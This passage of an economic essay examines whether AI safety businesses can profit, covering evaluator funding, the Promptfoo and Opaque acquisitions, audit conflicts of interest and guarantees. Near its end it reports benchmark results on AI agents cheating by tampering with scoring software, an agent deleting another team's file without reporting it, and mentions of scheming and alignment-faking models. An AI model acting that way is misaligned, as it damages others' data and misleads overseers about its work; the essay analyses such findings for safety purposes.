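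If Anthropic paid exactly $300 million, investors held half of the shares, and every share received the same amount, the investors would have received $150 million for their $55.5 million, or 2.7 times their money. The $24 million invested in February would have earned no profit, because the 8% of the company it bought would have returned $24 million. The $31.5 million invested earlier would have bought 42% of the company and returned $126 million, or four times as much. If those earlier investors had waited four years on average, they would have earned about 41% a year.

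At half that price, the earlier investors would only have doubled their money, and the February investors would have lost half of theirs unless their contract let them take their money out first, as such contracts often do. The calculation depends on the assumed price and shareholding, so it illustrates how an investor could profit and does not estimate what anyone earned.

A firm that raises more money has to sell for more to give its investors the same return. If HiddenLayer's investors hold 60% of the company and want to triple their $155 million, it will have to sell for about $775 million, almost twice the reported price of Fiddler.

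Sales alone also can't show the average return, because they exclude firms that fail without finding a buyer. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists 37 cybersecurity deals announced in October. Such a list can include a firm that sold for less than its investors had put in, but not one that closed without a sale. For example, a fund might put $10 million into each of ten safety companies, of which two sell and return four times the fund's money, and eight close and return nothing. The fund would get back $80 million of its $100 million, but someone who looked only at the two sales would think it had quadrupled its money.

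## Which gaps in developers' practices a seller can profit from

A firm can find paying customers and still fail premise 4, which requires it to keep enough of the value it creates to reward its investors. How much it keeps depends on who else could do the work and how long the gap lasts. A firm can earn money in four ways from something a developer leaves undone.

| Route | Who pays | Main rival | What ends the business |
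|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the missing safeguard to the developer | A handful of developers | The developer's own staff, and non-profits that charge nothing | The developer builds the safeguard, buys the seller or withdraws access |
| Sell deployers a repair | Many deployers | The developer, cloud providers and large security companies | The repair becomes a standard feature |
| Sell information about the gap | Insurers, investors and governments | Free published research | The findings leak, or the developer refuses access |
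| Trade on the developer's share price | Other traders, who lose what this one gains | Anyone who spots the gap first | The price adjusts |

### When the customer is the developer

Leading developers are so few that each one matters a great deal to its suppliers. If an evaluation firm has four customers that each pay $2 million a year, and its costs are $7 million, it earns $1 million a year. If one customer leaves, the firm loses $1 million a year until it can cut its costs. The developers know this, so each can press for a lower price or gentler terms.

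A developer can also do the work itself. If its own engineers could run the same tests for $1.5 million a year, it has no reason to pay an outsider $2 million, even if the tests prevent $10 million of losses. In that case, the seller keeps very little of the value it creates. A bank with no AI researchers would find it much harder to run the tests itself.

A developer can hire expertise, but it will always need an outsider to confirm its safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can do this, as well as add an independent method and supplement the developer's expertise. The law strengthens this demand a little. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent external assessors under specified conditions, although experts barely agree on how such assessments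 should work or what should happen to the results.

The evaluator still depends on the developer for access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Many rigorous audits require more than sending a model prompts and reading its answers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that developers have reportedly withheld details of their models and set very short deadlines.

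*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights in the contract, so that a developer can't easily restrict them once a review is under way. In return, the developer could insist on vetting the evaluators, issuing their computers and logging what they do. But the developer has to agree to those access rights, and an evaluator with only three other possible customers has little power to insist on them.

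### Evaluators who charge and evaluators who refuse payment

Developers pay some outside evaluators. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients to pay fair market value, because it wants evaluation to resemble larger, well-established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. The norms don't include prices, so they confirm that there is a market but not how large it is.

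METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large quantities of free tokens from them. It is funded by donations and a small income from advising the European AI Office, and it can't accept gifts from employees of the leading developers. It believes independent funding helps keep its research accurate and free to follow the most promising directions.

This policy is expensive. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR must compete with the developers for people who understand the newest safety research. For a firm that charges, METR is the free rival that Ho warned about. But METR can do only as much work as its donors fund, which leaves some room for paid evaluators.

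METR refuses payment, but the developers still have bargaining power over it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they use internally. Any of the four could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its confidential information. They could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says it made such choices partly because it needs good working relationships.

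The companies made an important concession by giving up any right to approve the industry-wide report. Some of them had held that right over earlier evaluations. But if a non-profit with secure funding has to be this careful, a startup that also needs the developers' fees will find it harder to deliver bad news.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on the company it is judging. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. A common fund would protect an evaluator from a single angry customer, but if the developers ran the fund together, the evaluator would have one customer instead of four.

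### When the repair becomes a standard feature

There are many deployers, so no single one can dictate terms. If a gap costs them money, they will pay for what the developer left out, such as a filter that stops a model from leaking customer records. The danger to the seller is that the developer could notice the same demand and fill the gap itself.

In the earlier example, a tool cost a deployer $100,000 a year and prevented $200,000 of losses. Suppose the deployer bears all of those losses, and the developer narrows the gap by adding a free safeguard that prevents $150,000 of them. The tool now prevents only $50,000 that the safeguard would miss, so the deployer will pay at most that much. If the tool costs $40,000 a year to provide, the seller's profit falls from $60,000 per customer to $10,000 at best. The deployer is better off, and the safeguard may also protect thousands of companies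 that would never have bought a separate tool.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a service that detects misuse of its Claude models while the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to release it in phases from the autumn. It will also work through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, where many deployers get their models. A startup selling misuse detection to Claude's business customers would have to offer something this service lacks.

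A developer may instead leave room for outside products. *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a feature called inference hooks lets a company's security team inspect every prompt and tool call before Claude processes it. The feature works with products from Netskope, Palo Alto and Zscaler. These sellers can still sell their products, but they are established security companies, and they rely on a connection that Anthropic controls.

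A product that fixes a gap can still be profitable if it earns back its cost before the developer fixes the gap itself. A product that costs $3 million to build and brings in $2 million a year after running costs needs 18 months to break even. Products that work across several developers' models should last longer, because a deployer that uses those models wants one set of tests and controls for all of them, and a developer has little reason to supply good ones for its rivals' models.

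### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo, founded in 2024, sold a product of this kind. The user specifies prompts, expected answers and scoring rules. The software runs the prompts through one or more models, scores the replies and shows whether a new version behaves differently from the old one. It can also simulate attacks. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it and 130,000 were active each month. The company had 23 staff.

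In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and integrate Promptfoo's security tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and run agents. It said teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already trusted Promptfoo's tools.

OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo, so outsiders can't calculate what investors gained. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) puts Promptfoo's total funding at $23.6 million, including $18.4 million raised the previous July. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cites a valuation of about $119 million from the data firm PitchBook. If the July investors bought in at that valuation, they owned about 15% of the company. They would then have broken even at a sale price of $119 million and tripled their money at about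 $357 million. Earlier investors presumably paid less for their shares and did better.

Deployers that use Frontier should get tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks and tool misuse, along with records to show regulators. Others can keep using the free, open-source version of Promptfoo. In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down Evals, its testing product, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. Evals users lose an OpenAI-hosted dashboard and have to rebuild their tests, but they can then run them on their own machines.

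Promptfoo's founders promised that it would go on supporting many providers after the purchase, and OpenAI's June instructions still let users choose whose model to test. A bank can therefore use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, but OpenAI now owns the test. TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo* argues that Promptfoo's selling point was its neutrality, and that its default grader for simulated attacks already ran on an OpenAI model.

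This is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence of bias. Because the code is open, outsiders can look for unfair scoring and could develop a separate version if they found it. They would find it harder to notice if OpenAI's engineers gave tests of rival models less attention. The purchase also lets a new testing company use its neutrality as a selling point, though its investors may well hope that another developer buys the company.

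### Anthropic's purchase of Opaque

Opaque's technology lets an AI system work on sensitive data inside a protected part of the computer's hardware. The hardware supplies proof that not even Opaque can read the data. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed Anthropic among Opaque's customers in May, with ServiceNow, Accenture and Encore Capital. Five months later Anthropic bought the company. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* reports that Anthropic will absorb Opaque's technology and staff to secure agents' work.

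Opaque's other customers may have lost their supplier. The Japanese security site セキュリティ対策Lab reports in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (2026) that Opaque is moving to close its business, although its open-source work will continue. If so, Anthropic's purchase narrowed the market more than OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo did. Promptfoo's users kept the tool, though it no longer has a neutral owner. Opaque's customers would have to find another product or get the protection through Anthropic.

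Opaque also shows how a developer can go from being a seller's customer to being its owner. This can be good for the seller's investors, because a buyer that already uses a product knows what it is worth. But hoping for such a sale can lead a firm to build what one developer wants and neglect customers who use other models. After the sale, the developer may offer improvements to the technology only to its own customers.

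### Selling information about the gap

A seller might avoid both problems by finding someone else who needs to know how safe a developer's models are. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of the leading developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he hopes insurers will consider audits when they set prices, companies will ask for them before buying AI, and investors will check safety before they invest. He also wants governments to require audits when they buy AI for health or defence. According to The Decoder, pressure from business customers and insurers could push developers towards outside oversight without a legal requirement.

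An insurer's demand is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose it plans to insure 100 deployers of the same model, each for $1 million at a premium of $25,000. The insurer thinks the model is equally likely to be good, with a 1% chance that each deployer makes a claim, or bad, with a 3% chance. It therefore expects to pay $20,000 in claims per deployer and earn $5,000 on each, or $500,000 in all.

If an evaluator can tell the insurer whether the model is good or bad, the insurer can decide whether to sell coverage. If the model is good, expected claims are only $10,000 and the insurer earns $15,000 per deployer. If the model is bad, the insurer declines to sell coverage and earns nothing. Its expected profit rises to $7,500 per deployer, or $750,000 in total, so the evaluator's report is worth up to $250,000 to this insurer. If only ten deployers used the model, the report would be worth up to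 $25,000. AI is hard to insure because many companies depend on one model, but information about that model is more valuable for the same reason.

If the evaluation costs $1 million, the evaluator needs more than four such customers to make a profit. Some may not pay, because an insurer can copy its competitors' prices without buying the report. Publishing the findings would put the most pressure on the developer but leave the evaluator with nothing to sell. METR publishes as much as it can, which makes it useful to everyone and hard for competitors to undercut on price.

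The evaluator also needs the developer to grant it access. An investor can make access a condition of funding, and an insurer can make it a condition of cover, but a popular developer can find another investor that asks for less. A government is in a much stronger position because it can require access by law.

Governments already spend a little on such work. METR has a contract with the European AI Office, and its funders include the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of the other money comes from people who want the market to exist. AVERI's funders include Ralston and the AI Underwriting Company. Both would benefit if audits became routine, though no donor provides most of AVERI's funding. Several developers have also offered AVERI free use of their models.

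### Trading on a developer's share price

Someone who knows that a developer is less safe than it appears could sell its shares short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if it can buy them back at a lower price. This doesn't require a customer or the developer's cooperation.

The security firm MedSec once made money this way. It found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and, without first telling the manufacturer, took the findings to the short seller Muddy Waters. MedSec's payment depended on how well Muddy Waters' bet against the shares did. Muddy Waters published the findings in August 2016, and the shares fell about 5% that day. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed the weaknesses, and St. Jude released a software fix. The trade probably hastened the fix, but it also alerted attackers to the weaknesses while patients still had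 the devices in their bodies.

Researchers measure the effect of such news with an event study, which compares a share's return with the return it would normally have had on that day:

abnormal return = R − (α + βR_m)

R is the share's return, R_m is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. On 8 February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell about 7.7% after an advertisement showed Bard, Google's chatbot, making a factual error about a space telescope, while the Nasdaq index fell about 1.7%. If α was zero and β was 1.1, the normal return would have been −1.9%, so the abnormal return was −5.8%.

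The wrong answer about astronomy was probably not the main cause of such a huge loss. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors feared that Google was falling behind. The same fear could make a developer's shares rise when it releases a model too early. We can't separate these effects in a single event, so finding a typical reaction requires a study of many incidents.

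Data breaches are a better-studied comparison. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found in 2004 that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. At that rate, a trader who spent $500,000 investigating a developer would need to short about $24 million of shares to recover the cost. The same study found that the shares of security companies rose by about 1.4%, so a trader could also have profited by buying those.

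Many developers are hard to bet against because their shares don't trade publicly. Of the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded, five were privately held at the start of 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). Meta and Alibaba are publicly traded, as is Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, and Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A trader could short a listed company that owned part of a private developer, but a fall in the developer's value would have little effect on the owner's shares. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, when Microsoft was worth roughly $4 trillion. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have reduced Microsoft's by about a third of one per cent, which is less than its shares often move in a day.

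Employees and embedded evaluators know the most about a developer's safety, but they would risk prosecution for insider trading if they used confidential information to short its shares. The share price also reflects only the losses investors expect the company itself to bear. If a developer saves $100 million by dropping a safeguard and outsiders bear all the resulting harm, its shares should rise.

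### Matching the routes to the causes

The easiest gaps for a seller to start with are those caused by inability. A developer that wants a safeguard but can't build it quickly will pay for one, and so will the developer's customers while they wait. But developers learn, hire and buy companies, so the seller has to find new problems faster than developers solve the old ones. Selling the company to a developer may be the most realistic way for the seller's investors to profit.

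A developer that is unwilling to fix a gap won't buy a fix, but deployers may still pay for one if they suffer the losses. Insurers and investors may pay for information about the gap if the losses would reach them, and higher premiums or the loss of investors would then give the developer a new reason to act. When the harm falls on third parties, none of these buyers has much reason to pay, and a short seller has no expected fall in the share price to bet on. The seller then needs a government that will either buy the information or make the developer pay for the harm.

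Fear of rivals is the hardest cause to turn into a business. The obvious product would check that every developer is keeping to a joint slowdown, without exposing trade secrets. The most likely customers are governments, or the developers acting together, and neither has much reason to place a large order before there is an agreement to verify. A seller would therefore have to develop the product in advance and survive on other income. Lucid Computing might do this by selling proof of where an AI computation takes place to companies that need it for ordinary legal reasons.

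## Whether buyers can tell a safety product that works

A year without an accident is weak evidence that a safety product works, because most years would have passed without one anyway. Suppose a bank has a 12% chance each year of a data leak that would cost it $1 million. A good guardrail cuts the chance to 2%, which is worth $100,000 a year to the bank, and a useless one leaves it at 12%. The bank buys a guardrail that it thinks is equally likely to be good or useless. After *n* years without a leak, the probability that the guardrail is good is

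0.98ⁿ / (0.98ⁿ + 0.88ⁿ)

The probability that the product works is 53% after one year without a leak and still only 75% after ten. A leak in the first year would be much stronger evidence, cutting the probability to 14%, but by then the bank would have lost its $1 million.

Many safety products are credence goods, meaning that buyers struggle to judge their quality even after using them, but some are easier to judge than others. Before a bank buys a guardrail, it can send it 1,000 known attacks and count how many get through, though real attackers may invent new ones. The bank can also see that a testing tool works when the tool finds a fault that the bank's own engineers can confirm. Protection against rare disasters is the hardest to judge.

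Someone who sees many customers' records can tell whether a product works sooner than any one customer can. Among 1,000 such banks using the guardrail, about 20 would have a leak each year if it was good and about 120 if it was useless, so an insurer that covered them all could tell which within a year. But the banks have little reason to publish their leaks, so most buyers will never see those numbers.

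### How useless products drive out good ones

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars.

The market for guardrails could fail in the same way. Suppose a good guardrail costs $60,000 to make and is worth $100,000 to a buyer, while a useless one is worth nothing. If half of those on sale are good and buyers can't tell which, they will offer at most $50,000, the average value. Makers of good guardrails would then lose at least $10,000 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only useless guardrails are left and offer nothing. The $40,000 of value that each good guardrail would have created is lost.

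The maker of the good guardrail can stay in the market only if buyers think that at least 60% of the guardrails on sale are good. It can't easily wait for its record to convince them, because the bank in the example would need four clean years before it was 60% sure that its guardrail was good.

Spending on AI security is growing quickly, so this market has evidently not collapsed, but that may be because buyers are too optimistic. If they believed 80% of guardrails were good when only half were, they would pay $80,000. The maker of a good one would earn $20,000 on each sale, while the maker of a useless one that cost nothing to produce would earn the full $80,000. Such mistakes are plausible, since participants in Fu and Hanaki's experiment offered more for an AI detector's help than for other people's, although the detector helped them no more.

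Investors could profit from such a market, but its customers would have false assurance, which is more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence justifies. This can be worse than having no product. For example, a bank that trusts a useless guardrail may let its chatbot read records it would otherwise have withheld.

### When the audited company picks the auditor

A company that buys a guardrail wants it to work, but one that buys an audit may want only a favorable result, because the people who rely on the audit are the company's customers, insurers or regulators. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, it can replace a strict one with a lenient one, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

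The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measured pollution from industrial plants. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors hired by the plants tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when 59% were, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. More than half of the plants with a clean report were therefore breaking the limit.

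For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Under this system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants).

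The fall in pollution is the more important result for AI safety because it shows that honest audits can change what a company does as well as what outsiders know. The researchers made all their changes at once, so the trial can't show which mattered most. A common fund for AI evaluators, such as the one Tech Policy Press described, would copy only the trial's central payment unless it also assigned the evaluators and repeated some of their tests.

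Repeat checks would also be less effective for some claims about AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Mercure and Abrams (2026), in *The Profitable Market for Climate Risk-Washing*, describe what can happen without an accepted method. Asset managers must disclose their climate risks but can choose who supplies the estimates. They have an incentive to pick a supplier whose figures look credible and not alarming. Mercure and Abrams argue that even honest suppliers will find it hard to resist selling what these customers want.

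### Seals that attract the wrong customers

A certificate can mislead buyers if the companies with the most to hide are the most eager to get it. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

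Edelman checked more than 500,000 leading websites against data from SiteAdvisor, whose robots looked for spyware in downloads and gave each website a single-use email address to see whether it sent spam. By that measure, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy (*Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*). Certified sites did worse than uncertified ones, and the gap remained large among complex commercial sites, so the safety of simple sites with little to certify does not fully explain it. Edelman (2006) pointed to the issuers' incentives, since they earned a fee for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

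TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or website. Both TRUSTe's claims and Edelman's findings could be true, because a certifier can improve every site that applies and still attract sites that were worse to begin with. TRUSTe also assessed privacy, while SiteAdvisor tested for spyware and spam, so a site could pass one and fail the other. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

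Sellers of AI certificates could face the same problem, since deployers with flawed products have the most to gain from certification. A certifier that also insures its customers, as the AI Underwriting Company does, has more reason to turn those deployers away.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a startup that uses AI to automate compliance work, is a recent example of how hard it is for outsiders to judge a certificate. Two MIT dropouts founded it, and it reached a valuation of $300 million. In 2026 an anonymous Substack writer accused it of fraud. By April, Y Combinator had quietly dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

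The accuser, who writes as Deepdelver, compared what appeared to be leaked SOC 2 audit reports. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Deepdelver alleged that every report used exactly the same language about how well one security procedure worked. On 20 March, Delve disputed much of the account. It said overlap was normal because compliance platforms let clients adopt a standard set of controls, and that its templates were "starting points only", which customers had to review and finish themselves.

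These are allegations, and Y Combinator's decision does not prove them. The reports could have identical wording because an auditor tested the same standard procedure at each company and found that it worked, or because nobody tested anything. A customer who receives one finished report can't tell which is true, because they see neither the other reports nor the tests.

### How independent AI's evaluators are

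The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has published a standard for independence called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its checklist covers whether any staff on an evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or have an offer to start one next month. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

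One evaluator in METR's recent assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but the answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was still "No". Ties to a rival are another loophole. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't rule out the assessment. American heart associations are stricter about their treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

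None of this shows that an evaluation was biased. It does mean that a buyer can't treat compliance with AEF-1 as proof of independence.

Detailed disclosure helps a buyer judge whether an evaluator is independent. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 the organisation received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce took no revenue from the developers themselves, and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. Even so, more than a third of its revenue came from employees of companies it might have to criticise.

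### Rules for auditors and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for making audits trustworthy. Auditors' pay would not depend on the result, and lead auditors would hold no shares directly in the company they audit. Firms would keep audits separate from consulting, and people who move between a developer and an auditor would observe a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for easy terms.

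The researchers admit that strict rules could leave too few auditors, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. They suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical jobs within an audit that somebody else leads.

Auditors also need enough clients to stay independent. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The evaluation firm in the earlier example gets 25% from each of its four developers, and would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. They also warn that paying auditors the same whatever they find is not enough, because an auditor may still fear that a bad report will lose it future work or access. They therefore call for progress by the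 end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the companies they audit.

They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it justifies.

| Level | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
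| 2. Moderate | Careless safety work, and test results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Most concealment, including large training runs that the company has not disclosed | Very sophisticated deception, and hardware that someone has tampered with | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

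Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. In January 2026, only the first audit level was in use. They expected auditors to be ready for the second by the middle of the year, but judged the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible with current methods. Someone other than the developer would have to pay for audits at the third level.

An audit at the first level can easily give buyers false assurance. The auditor spends a few weeks or months with the system and largely takes the company's word for the rest, yet the company can truthfully advertise that outsiders have audited it. Buyers would have to learn to ask which level of audit it was.

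OpenAI's embedded assessments show why the details of access matter. A second-level audit includes staff interviews to help the auditor compare practice with what the documents describe. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Buyers reading the published findings will need to know these terms, and that OpenAI removes confidential information before publication.

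The proposal has its own conflict of interest, because its contributors include staff of Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work or influence if audits became routine. But the contributors propose limits on auditors that would make their own organisations' work harder, which counts in their favour.

### Tests that anyone can consult

Public test results can help buyers who cannot afford an audit. In early December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan, which also sells testing, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a free record of how AI models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. Most public data on models' safety comes from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

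One benchmark measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the software that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

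| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to affect a deployer's choice. A developer's name is a poor guide to a model's honesty, since Google DeepMind's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a spread a deployer might not have expected without the tracker.

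Gray Swan has a commercial reason to publish accurate results, because a respected tracker helps show its skill to possible clients, but it might also hesitate to embarrass a client. It publishes every result and has an independence policy. The tracker's list of changes mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, which makes the scores harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check.

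Published rates of cheating by AI models depend heavily on how testers look for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of cheating on cybersecurity tests. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Dreadnode, whose researchers checked 1,518 runs individually, found it in 37.1% of the runs that passed. The models it tested passed 41.5% of attempts on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so a buyer who relied on the pass rate would have overestimated their ability by more than half. Dreadnode sells security testing, so a high figure suits its business, but the audits also counted different things. Buyers should therefore compare models using results from the same test.

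The tracker compares models, so it is most useful to a deployer choosing a model. A deployer choosing a guardrail needs a similar comparison that tests the same model with each guardrail, under attacks the sellers have not seen. Such a test could considerably weaken the lemons problem for everyday failures. The maker of the good guardrail could then charge close to $100,000, because buyers who can tell which product is good would no longer offer only an average price.

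### Guarantees

A seller can also reassure buyers with a money-back guarantee, but this does little to keep out useless products when accidents are rare. Suppose each guardrail in the earlier example sells for $100,000, with a full refund if there is a leak within a year. The seller of a useless one has a 12% chance of owing a refund, so on average it pays back $12,000 per sale and keeps $88,000.

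A larger payment works better. If the seller promises $900,000 after a leak, the seller of the useless guardrail expects to pay $108,000 a year, more than the $100,000 price. The seller of the good one expects to pay $18,000, which leaves a profit of $22,000 after the $60,000 cost of making it. Any promised payment between about $833,000 and $2 million would let the good seller profit while the bad one lost money. Buyers could then judge the product by the guarantee, without understanding how the guardrail works.

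The guarantee is worth only what the seller can pay. A startup with little money could sell useless guardrails with generous guarantees and go bankrupt after the first few leaks. An insurer could back the guarantee instead, and would have good reason to test the product first. The contract would also have to define which leaks count and require the bank to keep up its other defences, since a bank that expects $900,000 after a leak may become careless.

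The rarer the accident, the larger the guarantee has to be. If a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the seller of a useless $100,000 product would expect to profit unless it had promised to pay more than $100 million if the disaster happened. Few startups could pay that, and if the disaster bankrupted both the seller and its insurer, the buyer would collect nothing.

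## Where profit and the reduction of extreme risk coincide

Premise 6 says that what earns a profit also reduces extreme risk. But a guardrail can sell well, make money for its investors and work as promised without making a catastrophe less likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, made the most careful case for the premise in *The case for AGI safety products* (January 2026).

Hobbhahn uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do safety research by itself, including projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He is less confident about systems far beyond that level. He defines an AGI safety product as one that makes AGI meaningfully safer and earns a profit. The company has to earn that profit from customers who use today's models, so the argument depends on how much of its work carries over to AGI.

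### What has to carry over

Hobbhahn's argument requires that safety work on today's models also help with later, more dangerous ones, which he calls transfer in time. He expects AGI to come from present methods, in which transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, get a large amount of general training and then reinforcement learning on longer and longer tasks. He also expects breakthroughs in memory and continual learning, but none that replace the whole approach.

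If Hobbhahn is right, evaluation software will need only small changes. A monitor may no longer be able to follow a model's reasoning, but agents will probably still write code and use other interfaces that people can read. Limits on what an agent can access will work much as they do now, whatever the design of its network. Hobbhahn calls this assumption "very load-bearing" and says that people who think safety must wait for advances in basic theory should not find his argument convincing.

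It also requires work on common problems to help with extreme risks, since far more customers will pay to stop leaks and jailbreaks than to find out whether a model is scheming. Hobbhahn concedes that in many ways these problems don't overlap, but he sees two kinds of exception. Sometimes one method would help with both, such as a good way of reading a model's internal workings. In other cases a solution to the common problem also reduces the extreme risk, as when access controls that stop a dishonest employee would also stop a misaligned model. A seller can improve much faster on common problems, because it sees many failures and soon learns whether a fix worked.

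His evidence is that since late 2024 researchers have observed "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, including models that scheme or pretend to share their trainers' aims. He says ordinary customers have encountered some of these failures too, and cites an AI agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a database. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent can delete a database through carelessness as well as scheming. A product that prevents careless deletions may fail against an agent that is trying not to get caught.

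A company's work reduces extreme risk only if it carries over from today's models to later ones and from everyday problems to catastrophic ones, so the shares that carry over must be multiplied. If half of the work is still useful on later models, and a fifth of that half also helps with catastrophic problems, then only a tenth of the work reduces extreme risk.

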